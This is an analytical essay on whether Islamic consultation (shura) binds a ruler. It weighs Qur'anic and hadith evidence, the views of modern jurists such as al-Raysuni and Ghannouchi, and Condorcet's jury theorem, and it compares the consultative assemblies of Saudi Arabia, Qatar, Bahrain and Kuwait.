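Concluding that the majority should decide a matter because it is "theirs" requires another premise. Joint owners of a business, for example, may agree to decide everything unanimously or to let a hired manager decide. Crone also reads consultation in both verses as a way for people in charge of government to reach a decision, so the peers of 42:38 might be a few powerful men. Al-Raysuni himself says that the Qur'an contains no explicit ruling on whether a majority's decision is binding.

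Asad argued for counting votes on practical grounds. He accepted that a majority can err, but said that a minority can too, and that nobody has found a better way for a divided body to decide. That is a good reason for an assembly with a deadline. It also means that the case for majority rule rests partly on human experience, not just on the verse.

Defenders of the advisory view prefer 3:159, where the verb in "when you have resolved" is singular. They argue that God would have attributed the resolve to the council if the council's decision had been final. Rida and 'Abduh had already answered that a man can resolve to carry out what others have decided. Asad replied more directly by citing a report, preserved by Ibn Kathir, in which the Prophet defines resolve (*'azm*) as consulting people of good judgment and then following them.

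A secure report with that wording would nearly settle the argument about the singular verb. But al-Raysuni cites a very similar report, in which a man asks the Prophet what prudence (*hazm*) is and learns that it means consulting someone and then acting on the advice. *Hazm* differs by a single Arabic letter from the corresponding word in the first report, so transmitters may have turned one saying into two. Al-Raysuni's version comes from a collection by the ninth-century hadith scholar Abu Dawud of reports whose chains of transmission do not name the Companion who heard them. It also describes a virtue, and a ruler who ignores advice may be imprudent without exceeding his powers.

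Al-Raysuni puts more weight on reports that discourage relying on one man's opinion, such as the Prophet's instruction to 'Ali. He also quotes the Prophet as telling Abu Bakr and 'Umar that he would not go against their advice when they agreed, and again infers that ordinary rulers have even more reason to defer. But the saying concerns two exceptional men, and taken literally it would let two trusted advisers outvote the rest of Medina. The report about prudence has the same difficulty, because a ruler who asks two people and gets opposite answers cannot follow both.

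### The Queen of Sheba

In the Qur'an, King Solomon sends the Queen of Sheba a letter demanding that she submit. She reads it to her nobles, asks for their opinion and says, in Asad's translation, "I would never make a weighty decision unless you are present with me" (27:32). Al-Raysuni takes this as a model for Muslim rulers. He relies on the fourteenth-century jurist al-Shatibi's principle that words the Qur'an reports without a rebuttal before or after them are true. The Qur'an contains no rebuttal of the queen's statement, and she later accepts Solomon's God, so al-Raysuni sees no reason to dismiss her policy as a pagan habit.

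Adnan al-Nahwi, a modern critic whom al-Raysuni quotes, thought the Queen of Sheba's consultation was only an administrative style, a way of "managing automatons or ruling the dead". Al-Raysuni replies that a queen with servile advisers would not have needed to say that she never decided without them. But autocrats often claim to consult. His appeal to the general character of the story is better, because medieval commentators admired the queen's conduct and God appears to confirm another of her remarks, that kings ruin the countries they enter.

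Al-Shatibi's principle still proves less than al-Raysuni needs. It shows that the queen truthfully described how she governed, but this does not oblige anyone else to govern that way. Al-Raysuni also infers the nobles' consent without comment, though she mentions only their presence. In the next verse they tell her that they are strong and ready for war but the command is hers. She then decides, apparently on her own, to send Solomon a gift and see how he responds.

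Al-Raysuni describes this as authority that her council granted her, which would make the nobles the source of her power. That is a fair reading, but the story also fits advisory consultation, since the ruler asked her advisers, and they gave their views and left the choice to her.

### Consultation as a barrier to tyranny

Many modern writers came to believe that consultation binds the ruler because they had lived under presidents and kings who appointed councils and then ignored them. The Egyptian jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi asked how anyone could speak of "those who loosen and bind" if they could do neither.

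Al-Raysuni thinks many authoritarian rulers do not start out wanting to be authoritarian. A man in power finds himself deciding alone, and when he asks for advice he hears only "You know best!" He comes to think he needs nobody, and the Qur'an warns that people who believe themselves self-sufficient overstep all bounds (96:6-7). Al-Raysuni's example is Pharaoh, who told his people that he was only showing them what he saw (40:29). Al-Raysuni holds the Egyptians partly responsible because they obeyed Pharaoh, and he suspects Pharaoh would have behaved better if he had met resistance early on.

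Advisory consultation makes a ruler less likely to mistake silence for agreement, because the ruler has to hear objections in public. It doesn't protect against a ruler who has heard the objections and doesn't care.

Rached Ghannouchi has built the fullest theory around this problem. Born in Tunisia in 1941, he co-founded the Islamist party Ennahda and wrote part of his main book, *Public Freedoms in the Islamic State* (1993), while hiding from the police. *Radical Islamic Democracy* (Sadek 2020) sets out his argument that God made human beings his deputies on earth and gave them reason, freedom and the task of establishing justice. An Islamic state therefore has two sources of authority, the revealed text and consultation, through which people exercise the authority God delegated to them. People cannot all govern directly, so a few must govern for them and accumulate power. Consultation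 is meant to spread that power out again, which is why Ghannouchi considers it mandatory and its results binding.

The deputies in this theory are the whole community. *The Approach of Shura in Rachid Ghannouchi's Conception of the State* (Rahman, 2021) stresses that Ghannouchi does not restrict consultation to religious scholars and uses it to argue for including women and non-Muslims in public life. Ghannouchi says in interviews quoted in *Islam and Liberal Democracy* (Wright, 1996) that Islam brought general principles and left Muslims to work out the programme. Jurists propose interpretations of the text, and the community decides which to live by.

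March (2021), in *What Is "Muslim" about Tunisia's "Muslim Democrats"?*, regards this as a major departure from older Islamic constitutional theory. Al-Juwayni had given scholars authority over an ignorant sultan because they knew more than he did. In Ghannouchi's account, learning alone is not enough, and even the scholars who interpret religious law for the state get their right to do so from the people. The people may also create new institutions and decide how those institutions relate to one another.

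The public in Ghannouchi's book is still religious. March calls Ghannouchi's ideal a "republic of virtue", in which citizens largely agree about God, morality and law, and institutions help them live by that law. Ghannouchi accepted political parties, including communist ones, but disliked the idea that good government comes from rivals checking each other's ambition. It is less clear how the theory would work when much of the population does not want religious law at all.

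Ghannouchi had to face that question after the Tunisian revolution of 2011, when Ennahda became the largest party in parliament. March finds that the language of God's deputies almost disappears from Ghannouchi's later work. His model was now the agreement the Prophet made with the people of Medina, who included Jews and pagans, and he treated it as a political pact rather than a sacred one. When Tunisians disagreed about putting religious law into the constitution of 2014, he argued that a constitution should contain what people agree on, and the final text did not mention religious law. A bare majority may bind a ruler on an ordinary law, but he thought the basic rules of the state needed much wider agreement.

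The theory of binding consultation cannot make officials and soldiers follow it, and it has not protected assemblies very well. In *Principles of Governance, Freedom, and Responsibility in Islam* (1987), the Sudanese politician Hasan al-Turabi held that the people who elect a caliph take precedence over him. Two years later, army officers allied with his party overthrew Sudan's elected government. Ghannouchi was speaker of Tunisia's parliament when the country's president suspended it in July 2021, and police arrested him in 2023.

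### The ruler's conscience

Defenders of advisory consultation have their own argument about responsibility. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet compares everyone in charge of others to a shepherd who must answer for his flock, and his first example is a ruler. If God will question the ruler about what happened to his people, it seems unjust to make him carry out a policy he believes would harm them.

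Some people who accept this argument still want to restrict the ruler's freedom. *The System of Mushawarat in Jama'at-e-Ahmadiyya* quotes an Ahmadiyya biography of the Prophet that allows a leader to overrule the majority only "in exceptional cases" and forbids him to settle an important matter without consultation. The leader himself judges whether a case is exceptional, so the restriction depends on his honesty.

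The weakness of the shepherd argument is that responsibility usually depends on power. If the law requires a ruler to follow his council, he answers for consulting it properly, arguing his case and carrying out the result, while the members answer for their votes. Muhammad Abu Faris, whom al-Raysuni quotes, counts this sharing of responsibility among the benefits of consultation, because no single person then bears the blame for a bad outcome. It can also be a drawback, since nobody in particular has to explain the failure.

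The more technical version of the argument applies the classical rule that a mujtahid must follow his own conclusion. It seems strange that he should lose this independence by becoming head of state. Al-Astal (2002), in *What extent does shura oblige the mojtahid ruler*, concludes that consultation informs such a ruler but does not bind him. After consulting, he does what he thinks serves the public interest, whether most of his advisers agree or only a few.

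Al-Raysuni replies that a ruler can keep his legal opinion without imposing it on everyone as law. This is convincing as far as it goes, because every legal system already requires something similar of other people. If a country has twenty mujtahids and one of them rules, the other nineteen must pay a tax he has lawfully imposed, even if each has concluded that it is unwise. They obey him without adopting his opinion. If they can do that without betraying their consciences, a ruler can do the same when he follows a majority he disagrees with.

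The reply does not solve the old problem of explicit texts, because a ruler who alone judges what a text covers can still disregard any vote he dislikes. In some compromise theories, whether the ruler must follow the majority depends on his learning or on the subject of the decision.

### "Most people"

The Qur'an's references to majorities are mostly unfavorable. Hasan Huwaydi, a leader of the Syrian Muslim Brotherhood, collected verses (including 6:116, 12:103, 23:70 and 34:13) in which most people lead the believer astray, refuse to believe or hate the truth, while the grateful and the righteous are few. He asked how anyone could defend a majority when the best people are always a minority. Ahmad Rahmani concluded from a long study of such verses that the masses have been wrong throughout history and that Muslims should give leadership to an upright minority.

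Al-Raysuni observes that appealing to people's good sense would make little sense if most of them had none. His main reply is that "most people" in these verses are usually pagans, hypocrites or others who reject revelation, and that they are not criticised for being a majority. The Qur'an also criticises elites, including the notables of Noah's people, who called him a liar and sneered at his followers as the lowest among them, and the leaders of another nation, who threatened to expel the prophet Shu'ayb. Anyone who took such passages as a rule for government would have to distrust scholars and ministers at least as much as voters.

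This seems a sufficient answer to Huwaydi. The verses concern whether to accept a prophet's message, while consultation takes place among people who have already accepted it. The verses do show that majority support alone doesn't prove a view right. Ibn Hazm, who belonged to a school that read texts strictly literally, made this point in eleventh-century Spain. He wrote that God has not commanded anyone to defer to the majority, and that a falsehood remains false even if everyone on earth supports it.

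Al-Raysuni calls this stubbornness. He says that in a real dispute each side brings its own evidence and sincerely believes the Qur'an supports it. Telling such people to follow the truth wherever they find it does not help, because if the truth were plain there would be no majority and minority. The same objection applies to Ibn Taymiyya's instruction to adopt the opinion closest to the Qur'an, since the ruler and his advisers may disagree about which opinion that is.

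Both men have a point, and they are partly addressing different questions. Ibn Hazm was right that a vote cannot make an opinion true. But a council has to choose a policy by some rule, and it can adopt the majority's policy without claiming that the majority is right. Asad took roughly this position in *State and Government in Islam*. Many Muslims quote the Prophet's saying that God will never let his community agree on an error as proof that the majority is right. Asad replied that the saying only rules out unanimous error. On his reading, someone will always dissent when the others go wrong, so the dissenter may be right.

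Al-Raysuni goes further and argues that the majority is right except in rare cases, and that law should follow the usual case. He cites hadith scholars who gave more weight to reports with more narrators, and jurists who preferred the view of most Companions. He also tells how 'Ali agreed with 'Umar that certain slave women should go free but later changed his mind. A scholar named 'Ubayda told him that the opinion of two reliable men, 'Umar and 'Ali himself, was worth more than that of one.

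Al-Raysuni's legal evidence is more mixed than he suggests. He quotes the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn 'Arafa on a court case with two trustworthy witnesses on one side and ten on the other. Some jurists preferred the ten, but Ibn 'Arafa says the most widespread view was that both sides carried equal weight.

### How often majorities are right

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when al-Raysuni's claim is true. Suppose that a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, that each adviser is right with the same probability *p*, and that one adviser's mistakes are independent of another's. With nine advisers, the majority is right if at least five of them are, which happens with probability

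$$P=\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{9-k}$$

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is more likely to be right than a single adviser if each adviser's probability of being right, *p*, is above one half, and less likely if *p* is below one half. Enlarging the council increases the difference in both cases.

| Who decides | How often the decision is right |
|---|---|
| Majority of nine advisers, each right 65% of the time | about 83% |
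| Majority of eleven such advisers | just over 85% |
| Majority of nine advisers, each right 45% of the time | about 38% |
| A ruler who is right 85% of the time, alone | 85% |
| The same ruler, if he gives way when at least six of nine 65% advisers oppose him | about 90% |

A council whose members have ordinary competence can be very good at finding the right answer, which supports al-Raysuni. An exceptional ruler would be right more often than nine such advisers, which supports al-Buti and al-Astal, though eleven advisers would do better than he would. The last row counts against a simple version of either view. Even the exceptional ruler makes fewer mistakes if a large majority can overrule him, provided that his errors are independent of his advisers', but he should not give way to a majority of five to four.

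These figures depend heavily on advisers judging independently, which advisers to a government rarely do. They read the same intelligence reports, studied at the same schools and know what the ruler wants to hear. Suppose a false report misleads the council on one question in five, so that each adviser has only a 25% chance of being right on those questions and a 75% chance on the rest. Each adviser is still right 65% of the time overall, but the majority of nine is right only about 77% of the time. Adding members hardly helps. Even an enormous council could not do better than 80%, because it would be wrong on almost every question where the report misled it. If all nine copy the same man, the majority is only as reliable as he is.

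Hadith scholars understood this problem. When hundreds of people transmitted a saying but all had it ultimately from one man, the scholars did not count them as hundreds of independent witnesses. Al-Raysuni does not apply the same caution to councils. Discussion makes the calculation harder, because advisers may correct one another's mistakes, which raises *p*, or may all adopt the error of the most persuasive speaker.

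The comparison with the ruler is also weak because nobody keeps a record of how often a ruler is right. The ruler is more likely than anyone else to estimate that he is right 85% of the time, and the people around him have reasons to agree. To know whether its leader is exceptional, a community needs critics who can speak freely, and probably some way of checking his past decisions against theirs.

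Many public questions also have no right answer in the theorem's sense. Experts can estimate whether a besieged town has food for another month, but they cannot calculate how much of its harvest the town should give up to end the siege a week earlier. Greater accuracy cannot settle that second question, because the answer depends on how people value safety, pride and property.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

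The argument from 42:38 holds even if the majority is often wrong, because people may decide about what belongs to them, even if they decide badly. Al-Raysuni supports this with the Prophet's conduct after the battle of Hunayn in 630. The defeated tribe of Hawazin came to him in repentance, and he wanted to return the captives, but his soldiers had already received them as spoils. He asked them to agree and offered compensation to any who preferred to keep their share. The soldiers shouted their approval, but he said he could not tell who had agreed, and sent them away until their leaders could report each group's decision.

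Of all the precedents al-Raysuni cites, this one shows the most care about consent, but it was not a vote. The Prophet needed the owners' consent, as he did with the dates at the Trench, and he offered compensation so that no one had to give up his captives because others were willing to. On that principle, a majority would also need the owners' consent. Majority rule is a rough substitute for consent when everyone must live under one policy and nobody can opt out or take compensation.

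The arguments from tyranny and from contract do not depend on the council's accuracy either. An assembly of mediocre judgment can still refuse to let a ruler imprison his critics. Under the argument from contract, a man who accepts office on condition that he follows a council must keep his word, however foolish he finds its decisions.

Al-Raysuni also mentions that people work harder for a policy they helped to make, pay their taxes more willingly and put up with more if things go badly. These practical benefits are real but do not clearly require binding consultation. A general whose officers know that he listens and sometimes changes his plan may get the same loyalty while keeping the final decision.

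The opposing argument, from the ruler's conscience, still applies even if he is wrong more often than his council. A ruler who believes that God will judge him for a decision cannot easily defer to his advisers just because they are more likely to be right. The jury theorem is therefore unlikely to change many minds in this dispute.

### Resolution 205

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy adopted Resolution 205, on the duty to consult, in Kuwait City in March 2015. The resolution quotes "thou hast taken a decision" from Qur'an 3:159 without commenting on its use of the singular. It also quotes the Companion Abu Hurayra, who said he had never seen anyone consult his companions more often than the Prophet. This remark describes how often the Prophet asked for advice but does not establish how often he followed it.

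The academy allowed democratic mechanisms without the philosophy of popular rule, and said each Muslim country should take account of its own circumstances. It also recommended teaching people about consultation through schools and the media, and asked scholars to look for new forms of it.

The academy did not explain why it left out whether a ruler must follow the result, but it belongs to an organisation whose member states include both absolute monarchies and republics with elected parliaments, and either answer would have embarrassed some of them. Under the resolution, a king could consult an elected council and then act against its majority vote.

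## Positions between binding and advisory

Some modern scholars think that whether a ruler must follow his advisers depends on how learned he is, what kind of question he faces, what he asked them for, or what he agreed to when he took office. These theories fit some of the precedents better than the view that consultation is always binding or the view that it is always advisory, but someone still has to decide which rule applies, and that person is often the ruler.

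### How learned the ruler is

The Iraqi scholar Qahtan al-Duri made whether consultation binds a ruler depend on whether he is a mujtahid. Al-Raysuni quotes his rule, which covers matters that no explicit text settles. A ruler who is a mujtahid decides these matters alone, even against most of his advisers, and only he may pass, amend or annul laws. A ruler must follow the majority if he is not a mujtahid, if he is one but has no opinion on the matter, or if he has authorised the council to decide and its members are divided.

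Al-Duri's rule lets a ruler who is a mujtahid follow his own judgment, in keeping with the classical principle that a mujtahid may not imitate others. A ruler without legal training must follow the majority. Al-Juwayni also required an untrained sultan to defer, but to scholars, because of their learning. Few heads of state today claim to be mujtahids, so al-Duri's rule would make consultation binding in most Muslim countries. Iran is an exception because its constitution reserves the highest office for a qualified jurist.

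The rule's weak point is that somebody has to certify the ruler's learning, and scholars who depend on him for their posts are unlikely to judge him unlearned. He can also avoid the clause that applies when he has no opinion by forming one.

Legal learning is also the wrong qualification for many public decisions. A mujtahid can work out whether a foreign loan is lawful, but his training does not equip him to judge whether the country can repay it. Many medieval jurists accepted that a man could be a mujtahid in one branch of law, such as inheritance, but not in another. If they were right, al-Duri's ruler could overrule the majority on some subjects but would have to follow it on others.

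### What the question is about

Taqi al-Din al-Nabhani, a Palestinian judge, sorted decisions by subject. In 1953 he founded Hizb ut-Tahrir, a party that wants to restore the caliphate, and Firdaus (2019), in *Kedudukan Kepala Negara dalam Sistem Pemerintahan Islam*, credits him with first compiling its draft constitution. His followers usually present his theory like this:

| Kind of question | What settles it | Precedent |
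|---|---|---|
| A legal ruling | The strongest evidence from the texts | Hudaybiyya, where the Prophet kept to the treaty although his Companions objected |
| A question for experts | The soundest opinion, even if only one person holds it | The wells at Badr |
| A choice of action that needs no special knowledge | The majority | Uhud, where the Prophet agreed to march out |

Wiki Hizbut Tahrir's *People's Assembly*, an article on an unofficial site that draws on al-Nabhani's book about government, describes how the Prophet chose a campsite near Badr. A Companion, al-Hubab ibn al-Mundhir, asked whether God had commanded the choice or whether it was the Prophet's own opinion about tactics. When the Prophet said it was his opinion, al-Hubab told him it was a poor position. He said they should move to the well nearest the enemy and block the others so that only the Muslims would have water, and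 the Prophet moved the army.

The theory explains why the Prophet acted on one man's advice alone at Badr but gave way to a large group at Uhud. It also avoids the absurdity of voting on whether a well holds enough water.

The evidence for both precedents is thin. Ibn Ishaq got the story of the wells from unnamed men of al-Hubab's clan, and nobody recorded how many people favored each option at Uhud. The Prophet doesn't say in either story what kind of question he is answering. Deciding whether to meet an army in the open or behind walls seems to require at least as much military skill as deciding where to camp, so a general could have classed Uhud as a question for experts and overruled the crowd. Al-Nabhani's categories may be better at describing how the two discussions ended than at showing anyone beforehand how to conduct them.

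Most large decisions also contain more than one kind of question. If a river threatens a town, engineers can estimate whether a higher wall would hold, but they have no special authority on whose fields to flood if it would not. *Consultation in Islamic Law*, by the Yemeni Supreme Court judge Husayn al-Mahdi, proposes that a legislative council hear specialists before it votes, with engineers advising on construction, merchants on trade, and farmers on agriculture. Al-Mahdi also wants religious scholars to take part whatever the subject, so that policy stays within the law. Because the experts inform the vote but do not replace it, nobody has to decide in advance that a question is purely technical.

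Feqhemoaser's *Validity of the Majority Vote in Government*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of Islamic law, describes a simpler division by the Iranian constitutionalist Na'ini. He separated written rules, which revelation has settled, from unwritten ones, which God has left to people. Only the unwritten rules are open to a vote. Na'ini therefore has to draw only one boundary, compared with al-Nabhani's two, but it is the old and disputed one between what explicit texts settle and what they leave open.

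Al-Nabhani's own party leaves less to the majority than the table suggests. Under Hizb ut-Tahrir's *Revised Draft Constitution of Khilafah* (2012 English translation of a 2010 text), only the caliph may turn religious rulings into state law. He also sets the budget, declares war and makes treaties. But he may not contradict religious law in the name of the public interest, for example by fixing prices. He must also keep to the method of legal reasoning he has chosen, even when another would give him a more convenient answer.

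Hizb ut-Tahrir's constitution lists seven qualifications for a caliph, including sanity, trustworthiness and competence, but does not require him to be a mujtahid, a scholar qualified to derive law from the sources himself. Al-Duri would make a caliph without that learning follow the majority of his council on new laws, while Hizb ut-Tahrir would let him legislate without the council's consent.

Summaries of the party's programme usually say that the assembly's majority binds the caliph on practical domestic matters such as schools and farming, but not on the army, finance or foreign policy. Wiki Hizbut Tahrir says that even on these domestic matters the caliph may accept, reject or modify the assembly's advice. It compares the assembly to a town meeting about a new bridge, where everyone may speak and the mayor decides. The bridge is a good test of the theory because its design is a question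 for engineers, but residents can decide for themselves whether they want one. If the mayor decides both, it is hard to see what the majority would decide.

### What the ruler asked for

Tawfiq al-Shawi, an Egyptian law professor who wrote *Fiqh al-shura wa'l-istishara* (1992), thought that writers had confused *shura* with *istishara*. He used *shura* to mean the process by which a community makes a collective decision that binds everyone, including the ruler, and *istishara* to mean a request for advice, which the person who asked is free to ignore.

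Organisations make this distinction all the time. A company's directors decide whether a merger goes ahead when they vote on it, but not when they ask a bank for its opinion, and the bank has no grievance if they disagree with it. Al-Shawi can therefore accept nearly every story of a leader who rejected advice and still hold that consultation binds, because the leader in those stories was only asking for advice.

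Crone also separates consulting subordinates from consulting peers, but she says early Muslims used one word, shura, for both. The Qur'an does not clearly support a difference in vocabulary either. In the master's thesis *Shura and the Contemporary Mechanisms for Its Implementation* (An-Najah University, Nablus, 2015), Sondos Sheikhali finds only three places where the Qur'an uses words from this root to mean consultation, including the familiar verses 3:159 and 42:38. The word *istishara* does not appear in the Qur'an.

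Under the third verse, 2:233, parents do no wrong if they wean a child early by mutual consent and consultation. This supports al-Shawi in one respect, because the parents are peers and neither may decide alone. But if consultation already meant a joint decision that binds both sides, there would be little need to mention consent separately.

Sheikhali lists other words that the Qur'an uses for asking advice. One is *aftuni*, "give me your opinion", which shares a root with fatwa. The Queen of Sheba says it to her nobles when Solomon's letter arrives. The king of Egypt says it to his courtiers after he dreams of seven fat cows eaten by seven thin ones. The courtiers cannot explain the dream, but Joseph, who is in prison, can. He predicts seven good harvests followed by seven years of famine, and advises the king to store the surplus grain. The courtiers' failure did not bind the king, and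 a person who asks for a fatwa may usually ask another jurist. On al-Shawi's distinction, both rulers were probably requesting advice.

The theory does not say clearly enough when a ruler must use shura, which binds him, and when he may use istishara, which is only a request for advice. If he may choose, he can call every meeting an istishara and never be bound. 'Umar's discussion of the land of Iraq shows the problem. He spoke to the ten chiefs as if the decision were collective, but they agreed with him, so nobody found out what would have happened if they had refused. To prevent such doubts, the parties need to settle which kind of consultation they are having before they know the result.

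### What the ruler agreed to

A ruler may also have to follow his council because he took office on that condition. A bay'a is a contract, and the Prophet is reported to have said that Muslims must abide by their conditions, except one that forbids something lawful or permits something unlawful. This theory does not require scholars to agree about 3:159. If a constitution or a group's charter gives the decision to the majority, the leader has to comply even if he believes that consultation is advisory. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who considered consultation binding in any case, argued in substance that a leader chosen on those terms may not invoke the advisory view once in office.

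Al-Duri's rule contains a small version of this idea. Under it, a ruler who authorises the council to decide must then follow the majority, apparently even if he is a mujtahid. Al-Duri otherwise let learning outweigh a majority, so he seems to have given the ruler's earlier commitment more weight than his learning.

Feqhemoaser reports that some Shi'i jurists, including Na'ini and Husayn-'Ali Montazeri, held that the ruler's authority itself depends on consent and a majority vote. In their view, a ruler who defies the vote undermines his own claim to office.

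An early precedent comes from the council that chose 'Uthman. In the version that *Consultation in Islamic Law* quotes from the ninth-century historian Ibn Sa'd, the six electors first reduced themselves to three. Al-Zubayr gave his say to 'Ali, Talha to 'Uthman, and Sa'd to 'Abd al-Rahman. 'Ali and 'Uthman then let 'Abd al-Rahman choose between them. Al-Mahdi tells the story to show that representative assemblies have a basis in the Companions' conduct. 'Ali and 'Uthman also accepted the procedure before they knew whom it would favour, so 'Ali could not easily complain that one man had made the choice.

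The theory faces an objection from another well-known hadith. The Prophet's wife 'A'isha wanted to buy and free an enslaved woman called Barira, but the owners insisted on keeping the legal tie that a freed slave has to her former master. The Prophet said a condition not found in God's Book is void, even if there are a hundred such conditions. Ibn Hazm concluded that every condition is void unless a text allows it. Ibn Taymiyya held that conditions are valid unless they conflict with a text, and took "not in God's Book" to mean contrary to it.

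Agreement can make consultation binding only if something like Ibn Taymiyya's view is right. The Ibadi scholars who voided Ibn Fandin's condition seem to have reasoned more like Ibn Hazm, though later Ibadis in Oman put a similar condition on their weak imams. A critic could also object that the promise forbids the ruler from deciding for himself, which is lawful, but people often give up lawful options in contracts. A man who sells his house, for example, gives up the right to live in it, and nobody thinks this changes God's law.

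Whether a ruler can withdraw from such a promise on his own depends partly on what kind of contract the bay'a is. Jurists treat a completed sale as final unless both sides cancel it, while either side can normally end a contract of agency. Hizb ut-Tahrir treats the bay'a as closer to a sale, at least for the community, which may appoint a caliph but not dismiss him, although the caliph may resign. On either model, it seems a ruler cannot keep the office while dropping the condition on which he received it, but he can ask to renegotiate that condition or leave office.

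A promise a ruler makes after taking office is weaker. The ten jurists to whom 'Umar ibn 'Abd al-'Aziz made his promise in Medina had not appointed him and had given nothing in return. Even an oath might not bind him. In a hadith that both al-Bukhari and Muslim report, the Prophet tells a man that if he swears to do something and then sees a better course, he should take the better course and make amends for the oath. A ruler convinced that his council is wrong could easily think the hadith applies to him. He has much less excuse if the promise was a term of his appointment, because other people then have a right to what he promised.

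The theory doesn't specify what people ought to agree to. Under it, a charter that gives the leader the final decision is as valid as one that gives it to the council, and founders and kings often write their own charters. Hizb ut-Tahrir's pledge, for example, is conditional only on the caliph following the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, which he can do while ignoring his assembly.

### Four questions to ask of any council

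No jurist seems to have drawn up a test from these theories. The following list is a synthesis of them:

1. Whom must the leader ask, and about what?
2. What happens if he disagrees with the answer?
3. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
4. Who can change these rules?

The first question matters because a leader who decides when to consult can avoid it when he expects opposition. *Article 23 explanation of draft* (2009), a commentary on Hizb ut-Tahrir's constitution, points out that the Prophet had no permanent chamber and called people together whenever he saw fit. Giving most presidents the same discretion would be riskier. A good rule names the subjects that require consultation in advance, such as new taxes or a declaration of war, so that the leader does not choose when the duty applies. It can also let people speak without an invitation. Sheikhali holds that every Muslim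 has a right to do so, except on some matters reserved for people of expertise and good character.

The second question has possible answers between "he obeys" and "he does as he likes". A charter could make the leader publish his reasons, wait a month and ask again, or give way only if two thirds of the council oppose him. It could also combine these rules and make them stricter for irreversible decisions. Most writers on shura ignore such arrangements because they are arguing about whether the leader or the majority has the final word.

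Tohed's *Sharʿi Guidelines on Amīr, Shūrā, and Resolving Differences*, a fatwa on a discussion forum, says that neither the Qur'an nor the Prophet's example fixes how many members a council should have, or whether the public elects them or the leader nominates them. The fatwa also lets the leader follow a minority opinion, so he could choose all his advisers and then choose which of their opinions to follow.

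Sheikhali wants the people to choose the members. Al-Raysuni tells a story about the Prophet's funeral that offers a small precedent. The Supporters asked to be present when the family washed his body, and the family told them to agree on one man. They consulted among themselves and chose Aws ibn Khawli. Al-Raysuni nevertheless thinks appointment may be best for specialised boards, such as those on national security or the economy. Such boards need protection against dismissal. Hizb ut-Tahrir's constitution contains a useful model, under which the caliph may dismiss judges, but not one who is hearing a case against him or his assistants.

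The fourth question is easy to overlook, but a council with broad powers on paper can quickly lose them if its rules are easy to change. The rules do sometimes have to change, and Sheikhali argues that the state may set new conditions for membership as the public interest changes. This is sensible if "the state" means a legislature, but dangerous if it means the leader the council is supposed to restrain. It is probably safest if neither the leader nor the council can change the rules alone.

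Tunisia's Supreme Council of 1861 did well on the first two questions and badly on the other two, because the bey appointed its members and could suspend the constitution on his own authority.

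## Consultative assemblies and state decisions on AI

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain each have a chamber called Majlis al-Shura, and all three governments have had to decide how to fund or regulate AI. Kuwait's elected parliament has a different name, the National Assembly, but it had more power over its ruler than any of the other three until he suspended it in 2024. The constitutional texts of these four monarchies specify details that classical jurists left open, such as who sits in the assembly and what happens when it disagrees with the ruler.

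### What the assemblies can do

The Saudi council is almost purely advisory. Its founding law, translated in Constitute's *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2013)* (1992), opens with Quran 42:38 and 3:159. The king chooses the speaker and 150 members, at least a fifth of them women, for terms of four Islamic years. The council must review every law, treaty and concession before the king issues it, but he does not need its consent. Its resolutions go to the king, who decides which of them the cabinet will see. If the council and cabinet agree, the king's approval settles the matter. If they differ, the council reconsiders and the king then makes the final decision.

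An earlier version of the rule, preserved in the University of Bern's *Consultative Council Establishment Act*, let the king decide as soon as the two bodies differed. The Saudi columnist Al-Qahtani says the added round gives the council a second chance to reach agreement because it represents the people. It is hard to see how the council represents people who had no part in choosing it. Still, a king is less likely to miss the point of an objection he hears twice. The procedure also follows the grammar of 3:159 closely, since many people give advice and one man resolves.

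The argument from contract does not help the Saudi council either. Under the Basic Law, citizens pledge allegiance to the king on the basis of the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, and promise to obey him in good times and bad. Another article bases government on justice, shura and equality, but a king who listens and then decides for himself can claim to satisfy it.

Qatar's 2004 constitution gives its council much more formal power. Under Article 106, an emir who rejects a bill must return it with his reasons within three months. If two thirds of the members pass it again, he must ratify it. But the same article lets him suspend the law when he finds the circumstances compelling, for as long as he thinks the country's higher interests require.

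Qataris elected thirty of the council's forty-five members in 2021, the only time they have done so. In October 2024 the emir, Tamim bin Hamad, proposed ending the elections. He told the council that it was not a representative parliament and that its powers would be the same whether its members were elected or appointed. About 90 per cent of voters in a referendum that November approved the change. The emir now appoints every member of the council, which has the power to override him.

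Qataris voted in a referendum to give up their elections, and the constitution makes referendum results binding. Someone who believes that a community's decision binds its ruler has good reason to respect the result. Namik Kemal, the Ottoman constitutionalist, thought a community could not hand lawmaking to one man even if it wished to. Qatar's emir still needs the council's approval for ordinary laws, so Kemal's objection would apply only if a council that the emir appoints is no longer separate from him.

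Bahrain's 2002 constitution created two chambers of forty members each. Voters elect the Council of Representatives and the king appoints the Shura Council. A bill normally needs the consent of both chambers, and if they disagree twice, they vote together. Two thirds of each chamber, or of the joint session, can override the king's refusal to sign. Even if every elected member voted for an override, it would need the votes of at least fourteen of the king's appointees.

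When the chambers are in recess, the king can also issue decree-laws, which the chambers must later approve or reject. Zawya's *Bahrain*, a 2026 news report, describes a decree-law that removed nationality cases from the courts. The king issued it in August 2024, and the elected chamber approved it about twenty months later, in April 2026.

Three elected members criticised the state's policy on nationality at that April sitting. Iran had attacked Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel, and the state was revoking the citizenship of people it accused of supporting or taking part in the attacks. Two days after the sitting, according to Anadolu Agency, the king said that lawmakers who had sided with traitors must apologise or join those who had left the country. On 7 May the chamber voted unanimously to expel the three, including its first deputy speaker. The Saudi newspaper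 Okaz (2026) reports that all thirty-seven other members had signed the request. Although the king removed nobody himself and the country was under attack, the episode suggests that elected members will find it hard to vote against him once he has made his wishes known.

Kuwait's constitution of 1962 gave an assembly of fifty elected members the power to block laws and vote out ministers. In 2006 the assembly voted to depose an emir who was too ill to govern. But it quarrelled with one cabinet after another, and many Kuwaitis blamed it for the country's stalled projects. On 10 May 2024 the emir, Mishal al-Ahmad, dissolved an assembly elected the month before. He also suspended several articles of the constitution for up to four years, including Article 181, which forbids suspending the constitution except under martial law.

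Applied to these bodies, the four questions to ask of any council have these answers:

| | Whom must the ruler ask, and about what? | What if he disagrees? | Who chooses and removes members? | Who can change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | The council, about laws, treaties and concessions | He decides after a second look | The king | The king |
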